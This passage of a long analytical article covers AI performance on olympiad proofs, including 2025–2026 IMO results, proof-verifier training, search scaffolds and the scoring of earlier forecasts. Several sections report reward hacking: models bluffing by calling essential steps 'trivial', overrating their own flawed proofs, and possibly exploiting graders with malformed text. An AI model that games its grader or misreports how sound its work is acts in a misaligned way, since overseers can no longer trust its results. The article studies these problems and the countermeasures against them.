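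| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 77.6% | 34.3% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.7% | 16.2% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 39.1% | 7.1% | 23.1% |

The best models earned almost full marks on the basic part but still lost at least a third of the points on the advanced part. In 2025, Google's gold-medal version of Deep Think scored 65.7% on the advanced part, while the best model from any other company scored about 23%. If the graders were equally strict, GPT-5.5 had roughly caught up with that experimental model by spring 2026. These percentages are shares of points, so they don't show how many problems were fully solved.

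The gap between short answers and proofs hadn't disappeared either. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 78.0% on a companion set of short-answer olympiad problems, slightly more than SU-01's 77.5%, but it earned less than half of SU-01's points on proofs.

### The 2026 IMO

Several companies claimed perfect scores on the IMO of 15 and 16 July 2026. The best-documented claim is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July. Anthropic gave the model each problem without tools or a scaffold and asked for a rigorous, complete proof. It collected four independent solutions per problem, each limited to 256,000 output tokens. One attempt reached this limit, so Anthropic replaced it with another at a lower effort setting.

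Three models, two of them Anthropic's, graded the solutions using marking schemes that another model wrote and Anthropic checked against published solutions. A solution counted as correct only if all three graders accepted it, and they accepted all 24. Human experts then graded one solution that Anthropic had specified in advance for each problem, and gave all six solutions 7 out of 7.

Choosing in advance prevented Anthropic from picking its best proofs for the experts. But six proofs are a small sample for checking the panel. Even if 39% of the proofs the panel accepted were wrong, six chosen at random would all be right about 5% of the time. The human marks are therefore much stronger evidence for a score of 42 on one set of solutions than for all 24 being correct.

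The model is less likely to have seen these problems in training, because its knowledge ends in May 2026, two months before the contest. However, Anthropic arranged the grading itself, so the result lacks the outside confirmation that the IMO gave Google's result in 2025.

The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had also announced scores of 100%. Xiaohongshu said that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score "under the IMO's official judging process". This implies that IMO officials graded its proofs, but the statement comes from the company. MathArena did not produce any of these three scores.

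An informal test suggests that olympiad proofs had become much cheaper. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, used its software to run eight models on the six problems and had the proofs graded without revealing which model had written them. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights are public, scored 30 points for 12 cents. The gold cut-off was 29, so a slightly stricter grader could have denied it the medal. A year earlier, MathArena had spent about $54 on each GPT-5 run at the 2025 IMO, and the runs averaged 16 points. The two tests used different exams and graders, but that can hardly explain a roughly 450-fold difference in cost.

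### Applying the criteria

As of October 2026, the results meet at least four of the six criteria set out at the start. The dates when they were met depend on how much weight one gives to companies' own claims and to grading by models.

| Criterion | Status | Deciding result |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Met | Deep Think on USAMO Problem 2, May 2025; confirmed by the 2025 IMO |
| Contest | Met | Google's five solutions at the 2025 IMO |
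| Assisted | Met | Probably GPT-5.4 in March 2026; Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 |
| Unassisted | Met | Claude Opus 5 at the 2026 IMO |
| Class | Likely, not shown | No single model has results on enough new olympiads |
| Hard | Very probably met | Claude Opus 5 at the 2026 IMO |

The only doubt about the existence criterion was that it rested on Google's word about one problem. IMO coordinators removed that doubt in July 2025 by giving Google's model full marks on two problems of medium difficulty, rated 20 and 25.

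**Contest.** Google's result also settles this one. The model submitted one solution per problem within the time limit and solved everything rated below 50.

The assisted criterion allows a released model to use a scaffold but doesn't require one. GPT-5.4 very probably met it in March 2026. To miss, it would have had to lose at least one point in every attempt at some easy or medium problem, which is unlikely given its average of 40 points. Human graders found that SU-01 solved all the easy and medium problems of the 2025 IMO, but the solutions had been public for months. Claude Opus 5 removes the remaining doubt about whether the criterion has been met, because it succeeded without help.

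**Unassisted.** The six solutions that human experts graded are enough, because the criterion asks for only one attempt per problem. Claude solved all the 2026 problems, so it doesn't matter how they are classified by difficulty. However, Anthropic replaced one attempt that ran out of space. If this affected one of the six graded solutions, a strict reader could object that Claude had a second try at that problem.

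The **class** criterion requires success in 80% of single attempts at medium problems from at least three olympiads. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all eight of its attempts at medium-slot problems from the 2026 IMO, if the model graders were right. However, eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and the attempts covered only two problems. None of the models discussed here has results on three olympiads held after its training. GPT-5.5 scored 96.7% on the basic part of IMO-ProofBench, which makes success likely, but that score is an average of points on problems that were already public.

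No model met the **hard** criterion in 2025, when the only IMO problem rated 40 or more was Problem 6. Claude's perfect score in 2026 meets it if at least one of that year's problems deserves a rating of 40 or more. An IMO usually has two hard problems, and even the lopsided 2025 exam had one. The gold cut-off also fell from 35 points to 29, which suggests that students found the 2026 exam harder.

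## What closed the gap between the generations?

After spring 2025, developers trained models on proofs, let them compute for much longer on each problem, and found better ways to check drafts. Longer computation and better checking were probably enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released months before the gold medals, to solve easy and medium problems. Training on proofs made valid drafts more common and checks stricter. It is less clear what made hard problems solvable, because the companies with the strongest models publish little about their methods.

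### A proof has no answer key

A program can't check a proof in ordinary language against an answer key. On Lemmata, Burnham described the obvious substitute, which is to have people judge whether many proofs are correct, train a model to imitate their judgements, and use its output as the reward for a second model that writes proofs. He assumed that the big AI companies had already tried this. Since the models he tested were still poor at proofs, he inferred that it hadn't worked well at the scale they had tried.

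He also expected reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its grader's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. With proofs, the easiest exploit is to bluff, for example by calling a gap obvious or citing an obscure result. Burnham thought some models had already learned to do this. o3-mini's tendency to call essential steps "trivial" fits his suspicion, although rewards for final answers could also have produced it.

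Grading each step separately had shown some promise. In 2023, OpenAI researchers found that graders trained this way were better at predicting whether a final answer was correct than graders trained only on whole solutions. But the problems were fairly simple calculations.

Burnham proposed two remedies. One was to use strong general models as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed better at judging proofs than earlier models, so it might be good enough to train a model at about its own level, which could then become a better judge. The other was to give the grader an outline of a solution and have it reward each step in the outline. He thought a model would struggle to fake "n=k+1", the missing reduction in Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, because an attempt either contains that idea or clearly doesn't.

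He thought the outlines might cost too much to write and that a model might still exploit the grader, and he said the idea, like most research ideas, probably wouldn't work. Another difficulty is that a problem can have several solutions. The proof of Problem 2 on the AoPS Wiki never makes the reduction as a separate step, so a grader that required that step would mark down a valid proof.

### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

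Three OpenAI researchers described their gold-medal model in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview from shortly after the contest. They had used reinforcement learning on tasks whose results are hard to verify, and early progress there had encouraged them to try for the IMO. They also ran several agents in parallel and had the model think for much longer. The interviewer put the increase in thinking time at about a thousandfold within a year, from a tenth of a minute to around 100 minutes. Noam Brown, one of the three, declined to detail the exact techniques.

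His colleague Sheryl Hsu was slightly more specific in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). She credited much of the success to grading outputs that aren't single answers and working steadily on hard problems for a long time. She said the extra thinking time the team added towards the end gave "surprising gains". She also said that these methods were not in GPT-5, which scored only 38% on the same exam in MathArena's test. The gap in scores suggests the methods mattered, but we can't tell from it which ones did.

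Google used a similar combination. Luong and Lockhart report that Google used new reinforcement learning techniques that drew on data about multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, along with the parallel thinking already built into Deep Think. Google also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions and included general hints on approaching IMO problems in its instructions. The announcement doesn't quote the hints, so they could range from "check small cases" to a list of standard tricks.

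Neither company explained how it graded proofs during training, how much computation it used in the contest, or how its model would have scored with any one ingredient removed. Their results show that the combination worked, but evidence about each ingredient's effect has to come from researchers who published more.

### More computation with a released model

The best evidence that older models could already do more comes from Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Yang is the UCLA professor whose claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro Burnham called unverified. The two researchers changed nothing in the model and put a scaffold around it:

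1. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour above the final answer and tells the model to report partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews and improves its draft. This gives it a second thinking budget, which it needs because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of thinking per call and almost always used them all on the first draft.
3. The same model, with a different prompt, checks the solution line by line. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete.
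4. In an optional step, the model reviews this list and removes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The scaffold accepts a solution that passes five checks and gives up on one that keeps failing.

Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure until it produced a solution. They reported that this method solved Problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 IMO with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later with Grok 4 and GPT-5. On the same exam, Gemini earned only 31.6% of the points when MathArena had it choose the best of 32 drafts. One likely reason for the difference is that revision keeps the parts of a proof that already work instead of starting over.

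The first version of the result depended on hints. Huang and Yang told Gemini to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2, the two problems that released models had almost entirely failed in MathArena's test. The induction hint reveals a lot, because the key to Problem 1 is a reduction to a smaller case. They later solved both problems without hints, using more computation, and concluded that the hints had only made the search more efficient.

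That conclusion is hard to assess because Huang and Yang don't report the number of runs. The model would count as solving the problem without a hint whether it succeeded in one run out of two or one out of 500, but those rates imply very different things about the model. They published all the proofs but don't describe any outside grading.

MathArena independently tested the published scaffold with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a different contest, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for undergraduates, which was held after the code came out. The scaffold raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5%, which would have moved it from 92nd to 3rd place among the 434 human participants. Since Gemini alone earned more than half the points, this is better evidence of improved reliability than of success on problems that the model almost never solves.

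The scaffold failed on Problem 6 of the IMO with all three models. Gemini found the easy arrangement with 4,048 tiles and then tried to prove the false claim that no arrangement uses fewer. Its argument wrongly assumed that a tile can't be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of the uncovered square in another.

### Training a better checker

DeepSeek, which had avoided learned graders in training R1, built one for proofs later in 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began much as Burnham had described. Experts scored proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. A model called the verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. If the expert gave s and the verifier predicted s′, the verifier's reward was

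1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward does not penalize a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 but invents the faults it lists. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

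The model that writes proofs also has to assess its own work. Shao and colleagues had noticed that, when it wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore paid it for honesty. Apart from a requirement to follow the right format, its reward was

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the model's own score, and m the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment.

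When m is 1, a model gets 0 for presenting a worthless proof as correct and 0.24 for rating it worthless. It gets the full 1 for a correct proof with an accurate self-assessment. If every proof is either correct or worthless, the model does best to claim success only when it assigns the proof a more than 50% chance of being correct. Marcus and Davis found this behaviour missing from the models of spring 2025, and rewarding models with this formula is one way to train it.

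A fixed verifier would fall behind as the proofs got better and their mistakes subtler, so the researchers retrained it on new proofs and eventually automated the labelling. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every fault it reported. A proof with enough confirmed faults got the lowest score the verifier had given it, and a proof with none got 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every check misses the same mistake, the process labels a wrong proof as correct and trains the next verifier to accept it.

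Human experts also graded the model's best proofs and gave it full marks on five of the six 2025 IMO problems. That is good evidence that the model hadn't simply learned to fool its verifier. The result doesn't show what training achieved alone, because the model also used a huge amount of computation on each problem. It started with 64 drafts, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

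The approach that Burnham doubted therefore worked once DeepSeek added checks on the verifier and kept retraining it. His first remedy was nearly right, since the verifier began as a general reasoning model. The success is little evidence for or against his second remedy, because DeepSeek's rubric described good proofs in general and didn't list steps for each problem.

### What training added, stage by stage

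Li and colleagues measured their small model, SU-01, after each stage of training. They started with a model that was already good at short-answer science problems and trained it to imitate about 338,000 solutions, checks and revisions, many of them for olympiad problems, written mostly by a stronger DeepSeek model. They then ran 96 steps of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, followed by 104 steps that rewarded complete proofs DeepSeekMath-V2 graded as valid. Finally, they added a scaffold based on Huang and Yang's. The table gives the percentage of points after each stage, with the proof scores from the two parts of IMO-ProofBench.

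| Stage | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| Imitation | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| Rewards for answers | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| Rewards for proofs | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |
| Scaffold | – | 91.0 | 49.5 |

Training the model to imitate good proofs made it worse at short answers but much better at proofs, so part of its earlier weakness was probably in how it wrote solutions. Rewards for final answers then raised its score on basic proofs by another 19 points. This gain complicates Burnham's suggestion that models were bad at proofs because nobody had trained them on proofs, since the rewards were for final answers.

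Rewards for proofs made almost no difference on the basic part but added 13 points on the advanced part. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since Li and colleagues don't report a version trained on short answers for the last 104 steps. Proof rewards may also have contributed indirectly to the earlier stages, because SU-01 learned from examples written by a DeepSeek model that had been trained with such rewards.

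Reward hacking remained a concern. Before DeepSeekMath-V2 graded the responses, a filter substituted a fallback answer for any that contained stray formatting markers or severe repetition. Without the filter, the model being trained might have earned rewards by producing text that caused grading errors.

The last stage of training also shows how a rare step can become common. When exactly one of eight attempts at a problem succeeded, the researchers stored that proof and reused it in later training until half of the model's new attempts succeeded. This can help with a bottleneck step only if the model finds the step at least once. Otherwise, the step has to come from a stronger model's examples or a better starting model.

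### The same search with and without proof training

Li and colleagues don't report how well their starting model would have done with the scaffold, so they can't say how much of SU-01's final score required training. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison at NVIDIA in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They made two specialised versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large general model. They trained one with reinforcement learning on proofs, using a reward similar to DeepSeek's, and the other to imitate a DeepSeek model's proofs, revisions and checks.

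All three versions then ran the same search on 30 problems, 20 of which had never been published. Each version wrote 128 drafts per problem, checked them itself, and revised the most promising ones for up to eight rounds. A jury of three models from other companies scored the results out of 210. The scores include only proofs that the version had accepted, except in the last row, which adds the version's best draft for each remaining problem.

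| Search round | General model | Reinforcement learning on proofs | Imitation of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 47 | 70 |
| 2 | 72 | 82 | 98 |
| 4 | 114 | 137 | 126 |
| 8 | 145 | 152 | 147 |
| 8, with best remaining drafts | 162 | 180 | 165 |

Imitation doubled the first-round score, but the advantage nearly disappeared with more search. From the second round to the sixth, the general model scored about what the imitation-trained version had scored one round earlier. The advantage from reinforcement learning lasted longer and was 18 points at the end.

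Training also made the model write more. In a related test, the general model used about 0.3 billion tokens to write 128 first-round drafts for each of the 30 problems. The same task took 0.76 billion tokens after reinforcement learning and 1.6 billion after imitation. Part of the apparent effect of training is therefore an effect of computation, because the specialised versions had learned to work longer on each problem.

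Adding drafts from a differently trained model helped more than adding drafts from the same one. Doubling the number of drafts from the version with reinforcement learning raised its score in that test from 135 to 139. Spending about the same number of extra tokens on drafts from the imitation-trained version instead brought the combined score to 159. Each specialised version solved some problems that the other missed, but first-round drafts from the general model solved none that both had missed.

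The comparison has limits. The general model came out in 2026 and may already have had some training on proofs, so it doesn't represent the models of spring 2025. The jury also consisted of models, and Moshkov and colleagues found that such juries make some of the same mistakes as the checkers they are meant to assess.

### How far checking can go

Training improved the checkers more clearly than it improved the final scores. In the eight-round search, the imitation-trained version accepted proofs for 21 problems, and the jury gave them all full marks. The general model accepted proofs for 23 problems, but the jury deducted 16 of the 161 possible points.

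Moshkov and colleagues also had all three versions check the same 300 proofs, a set weighted towards ones that are hard to judge. The general model accepted 32% of the wrong proofs even when all eight of its reviews had to agree. If the reviews were independent, each would have to accept about 87% of wrong proofs to produce this result. More likely, the reviews often missed the same errors. Huang and Yang had found that running their checker a few more times would very likely catch an error it had missed, but this works only if its misses are partly random.

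The imitation-trained version accepted 4.5% of the wrong proofs under the same rule. A panel of the two specialised versions, which required all 16 reviews to agree, accepted only 1.1% but also rejected 81% of the correct proofs. This strictness is acceptable in a search because a rejected correct proof stays in the pool for revision or later selection, whereas accepting a wrong one ends the search.

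Some mistakes got past every checker. One wrong proof received full marks in all 24 reviews by the three versions, although it relied on an invalid claim that one can freely rearrange the columns of a configuration. SU-01 made a similar mistake in its failed proof of Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO. At the 2026 IMO, NVIDIA's own checkers and the outside jury both estimated its system's score at about 32 points, but the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from the two hard problems.

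### How much ability was already there?

An ability is latent in a model if search can draw it out without further training. This definition is useful only if the search budget is limited, because a model may produce almost any proof given enough attempts. By this standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro very probably had latent ability on medium problems. The International Mathematics Competition result is independent evidence for this, and the hint-free solutions to the IMO problems also support it, although Huang and Yang's budget is unknown. It also now looks less likely that the experimental gold-medal models had an entirely new ability on Problems 1 and 2 of the 2025 IMO.

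We can't extend this to every model from that spring. Burnham saw the raw material for solving many problems in o3-mini, which is much weaker than the models Huang and Yang used. Their scaffold relies on the model to find its own mistakes, and o3-mini had greatly overrated its USAMO proofs, so it would probably have accepted bad proofs early and stopped revising them.

Search sometimes helped a model that already had proof training solve hard problems it had failed in single attempts. SU-01 scored 0 and 1 in single attempts on the two hard-slot problems of the 2026 USAMO, and got full marks on both with the search scaffold. However, a model graded the single attempts, while human experts graded the scaffolded solutions.

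The 2026 IMO shows the limits of search more clearly. NVIDIA's system used about 640 million tokens on Problem 3 and 650 million on Problem 6 within the time limit, and official graders gave it one point for each. In another four hours, it found a better proof of Problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially scored at 4 out of 7, but made no further progress on Problem 3. Claude Opus 5 solved both problems, according to the experts who graded its proofs for Anthropic, with a limit of 256,000 tokens per attempt, about 1/2,500 of what NVIDIA's system used on each problem within the time limit.

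A gap that large can't come from computation during the contest. Training on proofs could explain it, but so could Claude being a larger model or having learned more from its initial training on text.

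## How accurate were the forecasts?

Most forecasters expected an AI to win IMO gold later than it did. People who studied the problems in detail were better at predicting which ones the models would fail to solve than at predicting how soon the models would solve the others. Burnham's original forecast from March 2025 included no date or probability, so it can't be scored, but he and others also made numerical predictions.

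### Predictions made years ahead

AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed in November 2021 about how soon AI would master olympiad problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano eventually treated as exactly 16%.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano spelled out the terms on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the play-money betting site Manifold. Developers had to finish the system before the contest and give it no more than 4.5 hours for each day's problems. The system could write many drafts but submit only one, and only complete solutions counted. After the gold medals of July 2025, Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won.

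Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those IMOs, and that did not happen. He had decided in advance to count Problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, he would count Problem 3 instead. In 2024, AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which almost no contestants managed. But that problem was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, so Problem 3 counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. In 2025, Problem 6 counted as the hardest, and the experimental models failed to solve it.

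Christiano reckoned that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit as a forecaster, because Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had. Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit if there was no gold, because his 92% probability of that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

Christiano had competed at the IMO, and he thought this had led him to overestimate the difficulty. At first he considered gold by 2025 totally out of reach, and he raised his estimate only after looking at past problems and medal cut-offs. He also wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

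One reply to his 2022 post came close to predicting what happened in 2025. The commenter had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputed to be harder than the IMO. He argued that gold was much more likely than a solution to the hardest problem, because some years' papers contain many problems that can be solved by mechanical methods. He thought a specialised AI might score 35 points on the 2015 paper without being remotely able to solve the last problem, which was in combinatorics. The 2025 models scored 35 and failed the last problem, also in combinatorics, though they were general language models and not the specialised system he had in mind.

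Larger groups of forecasters were no more optimistic than Christiano. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including domain experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts gave an 8.6% chance to the gold medal that AI achieved in 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. Across all four questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

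*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces a list from social media of median predictions for the first AI gold medal, without identifying the forecasters. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. AI reached gold in 2025, so these predictions were too late by 18, 4, 3 and 1 years. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's gold-medal team, was also too pessimistic. In 2021 he predicted that the best score on MATH, a benchmark of short-answer competition problems, would be only 30% by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

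The best-known question on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, is *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). In February 2025, the median forecast was April 2026. The models that won gold that July were not open-source, so the question stayed open, and the estimate later moved to August 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights are public, scored one point above the gold cut-off in Cline's informal test on the 2026 IMO. If that result counts, the February 2025 forecast was about three months too early.

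A smaller question, Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*, had 15 forecasters and a median forecast of November 2025 as of March 2025. The middle half of the forecast ran from June 2025 to August 2026. Huang and Yang claimed gold for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a scaffold in July 2025, and Claude Opus 5 achieved gold without a scaffold a year later. Both dates fall within that range, so the forecast did well whichever result is accepted.

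### Burnham's probabilities for the 2025 IMO

Burnham published his predictions for Epoch AI shortly before the contest. He gave a 60% chance that at least one language model, most likely Deep Think, would solve three problems, and a 70% chance that AlphaProof would win gold if Google released its results. He gave a 5% chance that a language model would either solve Problem 3 or 6 or produce a genuinely creative solution.

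For his first estimate, he expected models to solve the two easy problems, so the total depended on the two medium ones. A model could solve four problems if both medium ones resembled Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, which Deep Think had solved, but it might solve only two if both needed the kind of creativity that the snail problem requires.

For AlphaProof, he looked at how often hard combinatorics problems appear, since it had failed both combinatorics problems in 2024. Eight of the previous ten IMOs had at least one hard combinatorics problem, but only three had two that were at least as hard as the snail problem. If there were only one or none, AlphaProof might get gold by laboriously solving the other problems. He therefore thought that even if it won gold, he might learn nothing new about its abilities.

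Google won gold with Deep Think, so the AlphaProof prediction cannot be scored. The reasoning behind it still held up, since the 2025 olympiad had one hard combinatorics problem and Harmonic's formal system solved the other five problems.

The 60% prediction came true if "gets 3 IMO problems" means at least three. But Burnham added that this would earn a bronze or silver medal, so he was apparently picturing three or four. The models solved five of the six problems, which requires solving Problem 3 or Problem 6, so his third prediction implied at most a 5% chance of the result that both companies achieved.

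### Scoring the 5% prediction

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score. For a single prediction it is

(f − o)²,

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If an event's true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²,

which is lowest when f = q. A forecaster therefore gains nothing on average by exaggerating or hedging.

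The experimental models solved Problem 3, so Burnham's 5% event happened, and he scores

(0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025,

or about 0.90. But Problem 3 was unusually easy for its slot, with a difficulty rating of 25. Burnham pointed out after the contest, in comments that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes, that over 15% of contestants had solved it, more than had solved any Problem 3 in the previous ten years. He had meant to predict whether a language model could solve a hard problem or show real creativity. By his own later assessment neither happened, and on that reading he scores 0.05², or 0.0025.

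The 60% prediction scores 0.16 if it means at least three problems. Averaged with the other prediction, that gives him 0.53 if the other is read as worded and 0.08 if it is read as he intended. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% both times would have averaged 0.25.

The forecast should be judged by its wording, because nearly any prediction could come out right if forecasters could redefine the event after seeing the result. Burnham could also have allowed for an easy Problem 3, since he warned in the same article that the mix of problems would affect the results. If the chance of such an easy problem was 8%, and a model's chance of solving it was 60%, that possibility alone would account for about 5%, leaving nothing for a solution to a hard problem or a creative one. Either the 5% was too low for the event he described, or he was giving the probability of a narrower one.

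The 0.90 score is still weak evidence about his judgement, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets that score on one in twenty of their 5% predictions. After the contest, he was "pretty happy" with his predictions overall, but he hadn't expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

### The markets before the 2025 contest

Traders put the odds close to even. The market on Christiano's bet stood at 45% on or before 12 July, three days before the first exam. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered only the 2025 contest. It allowed proofs in ordinary or formal language, applied the contestants' time limits, and required an announcement within about a month. Its price was 69% at one point but later fell to 52%.

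In their comments, traders disagreed about what the spring results meant. One cited the USAMO scores below 5% as a reason for doubt. Another answered that Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about 25%, and the first replied that researchers had tested Gemini after the problems were public. A third trader attributed the low scores to training on short answers, and thought the best systems for proofs were ones like AlphaProof, not language models. Burnham had also thought a specialised system was more likely to win.

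Some traders had already taken the mix of problems into account. As of December 2024, 14 people had traded on Manifold's *Will there be 2 or more combinatorics problems on IMO 2025*, which combined that question with whether an AI would win gold. Their prices implied a 74% chance of gold if the exam had fewer than two combinatorics problems and 51% if it had two or more. The 2025 exam had two, counting Problem 1, which is partly geometry. But Problem 1 was the easiest on the exam by Chen's ratings, so the number of combinatorics problems was a poor measure of difficulty.

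### Forecasts for 2026

In February 2026, traders on Manifold's *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad* put the probability at 62%, and one remarked that the price had stayed between 60% and 70% for a year. Doubters argued that a perfect score requires solving both hard-slot problems, and that models had solved only two of the ten First Proof problems without human help. Automated accounts wrote many of the comments, and some got basic facts wrong. One claimed that AlphaProof's 2024 score was nearly perfect, although it was 28 out of 42.

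The event happened in July. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and that the IMO's organisers officially graded their solutions and gave both perfect scores.

Manifold's *How many points above the gold cutoff* market had only seven traders in August 2025. They put the chance that the best AI would reach the 2026 gold cut-off at 90%, and the chance that it would finish at least 12 points above it at 54%. The actual margin was 13 points, but it depended as much on the students' scores, which determine the cut-off, as on the models. In 2025, a perfect score would have been 7 points above the cut-off.

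The outcome is less clear for the Manifold market *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score*, which stood at 43% in April. Deedy Das, an investor, reported a perfect score for Kimi K3, a model with public weights. According to Jurnalul, however, AI agents based on Claude, rather than the IMO, graded his test.

A prediction market's price can be a poor measure of the question in its title. In June 2026, traders on the real-money exchange Polymarket paid 82 cents for a contract that would return a dollar if an AI won IMO gold that year, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. On 29 July, after companies had announced perfect scores, the price was 57 cents, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. The rules rely on two outside projects, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, to show that an AI has won, so traders were betting partly on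 what those projects would recognise. Very little money was at stake.

Nobody seems to have published a probability for the 2026 USAMO before it took place. The contest would have been a useful test of forecasts, because GPT-5.4's score of 95% was a far bigger jump for released models than any seen on an earlier olympiad.

### Which forecasters did better?

The table scores the main predictions as worded. The early 2022 market probability comes from a trader who commented on Christiano's post that he had just bet it down from 58% to 40%.

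| Forecaster | Made | Event | Probability | Happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nov 2021 | AI gold by the 2025 IMO | 16% | Yes | 0.71 |
| Christiano | Nov 2021 | AI gold by the 2025 IMO | 8% | Yes | 0.85 |
| Christiano | Nov 2021 | AI solves the hardest problem by the 2025 IMO | 4% | No | 0.002 |
| Manifold traders | Early 2022 | AI gold by the 2025 IMO | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
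| Domain experts | 2022 | AI gold by 2025 | 8.6% | Yes | 0.84 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Yes | 0.95 |
| Manifold traders | By 12 July 2025 | AI gold by the 2025 IMO | 45% | Yes | 0.30 |
| Burnham | July 2025 | Language model solves at least three problems | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Burnham | July 2025 | Language model solves Problem 3 or 6, or is creative | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |
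| Manifold traders | Feb 2026 | Perfect AI score at the 2026 IMO | 62% | Yes | 0.14 |

Nine of the ten events happened, so the scores mostly reward optimism. Someone who gave 100% to every claim about AI would have averaged 0.10, better than everyone in the table. Six of the rows concern the same outcome, the gold medal of July 2025, so they aren't six separate tests.

The play-money traders of early 2022 made the most accurate long-range forecast, but it's hard to credit them with insight. Others noticed that the market behaved oddly at first, and traders had little reason to correct a price they thought was wrong because their play money would be locked up for years. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%, which was also more accurate than either bettor's forecast, and said it was just an intuition.

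The superforecasters were the most sceptical, giving gold the lowest probability, and had the worst score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was also too low, by 20 percentage points. Based on a few dozen written explanations, it suggests that some forecasters ignored the existing trend and relied on a general sense that the benchmark was hard, while others expected AI companies to be reluctant to report improvements. The median forecasts for four other benchmarks were much closer.

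There is less evidence on how well extrapolation works for olympiads. On the 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has scored so far, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that continued the current trend. But the algorithm did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Christiano pointed out in 2022 that theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. None of the numerical predictions for the 2025 IMO described here came from an explicit trend in olympiad scores, so we can't tell from them whether extrapolation would have beaten Burnham's method.

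Burnham had inspected the models' proofs, while Christiano and the jury member had mainly studied the problems. All three expected hard combinatorics problems to stay unsolved longest, and in 2025 they did. Burnham also predicted that a model could win gold by applying straightforward methods to a favourable set of problems, which is close to how he later described the experimental models' solutions. He could not have predicted this from total scores alone. But despite this close study, Burnham did not foresee how soon language models would write reliable proofs, and Christiano gave gold only an 8% chance.

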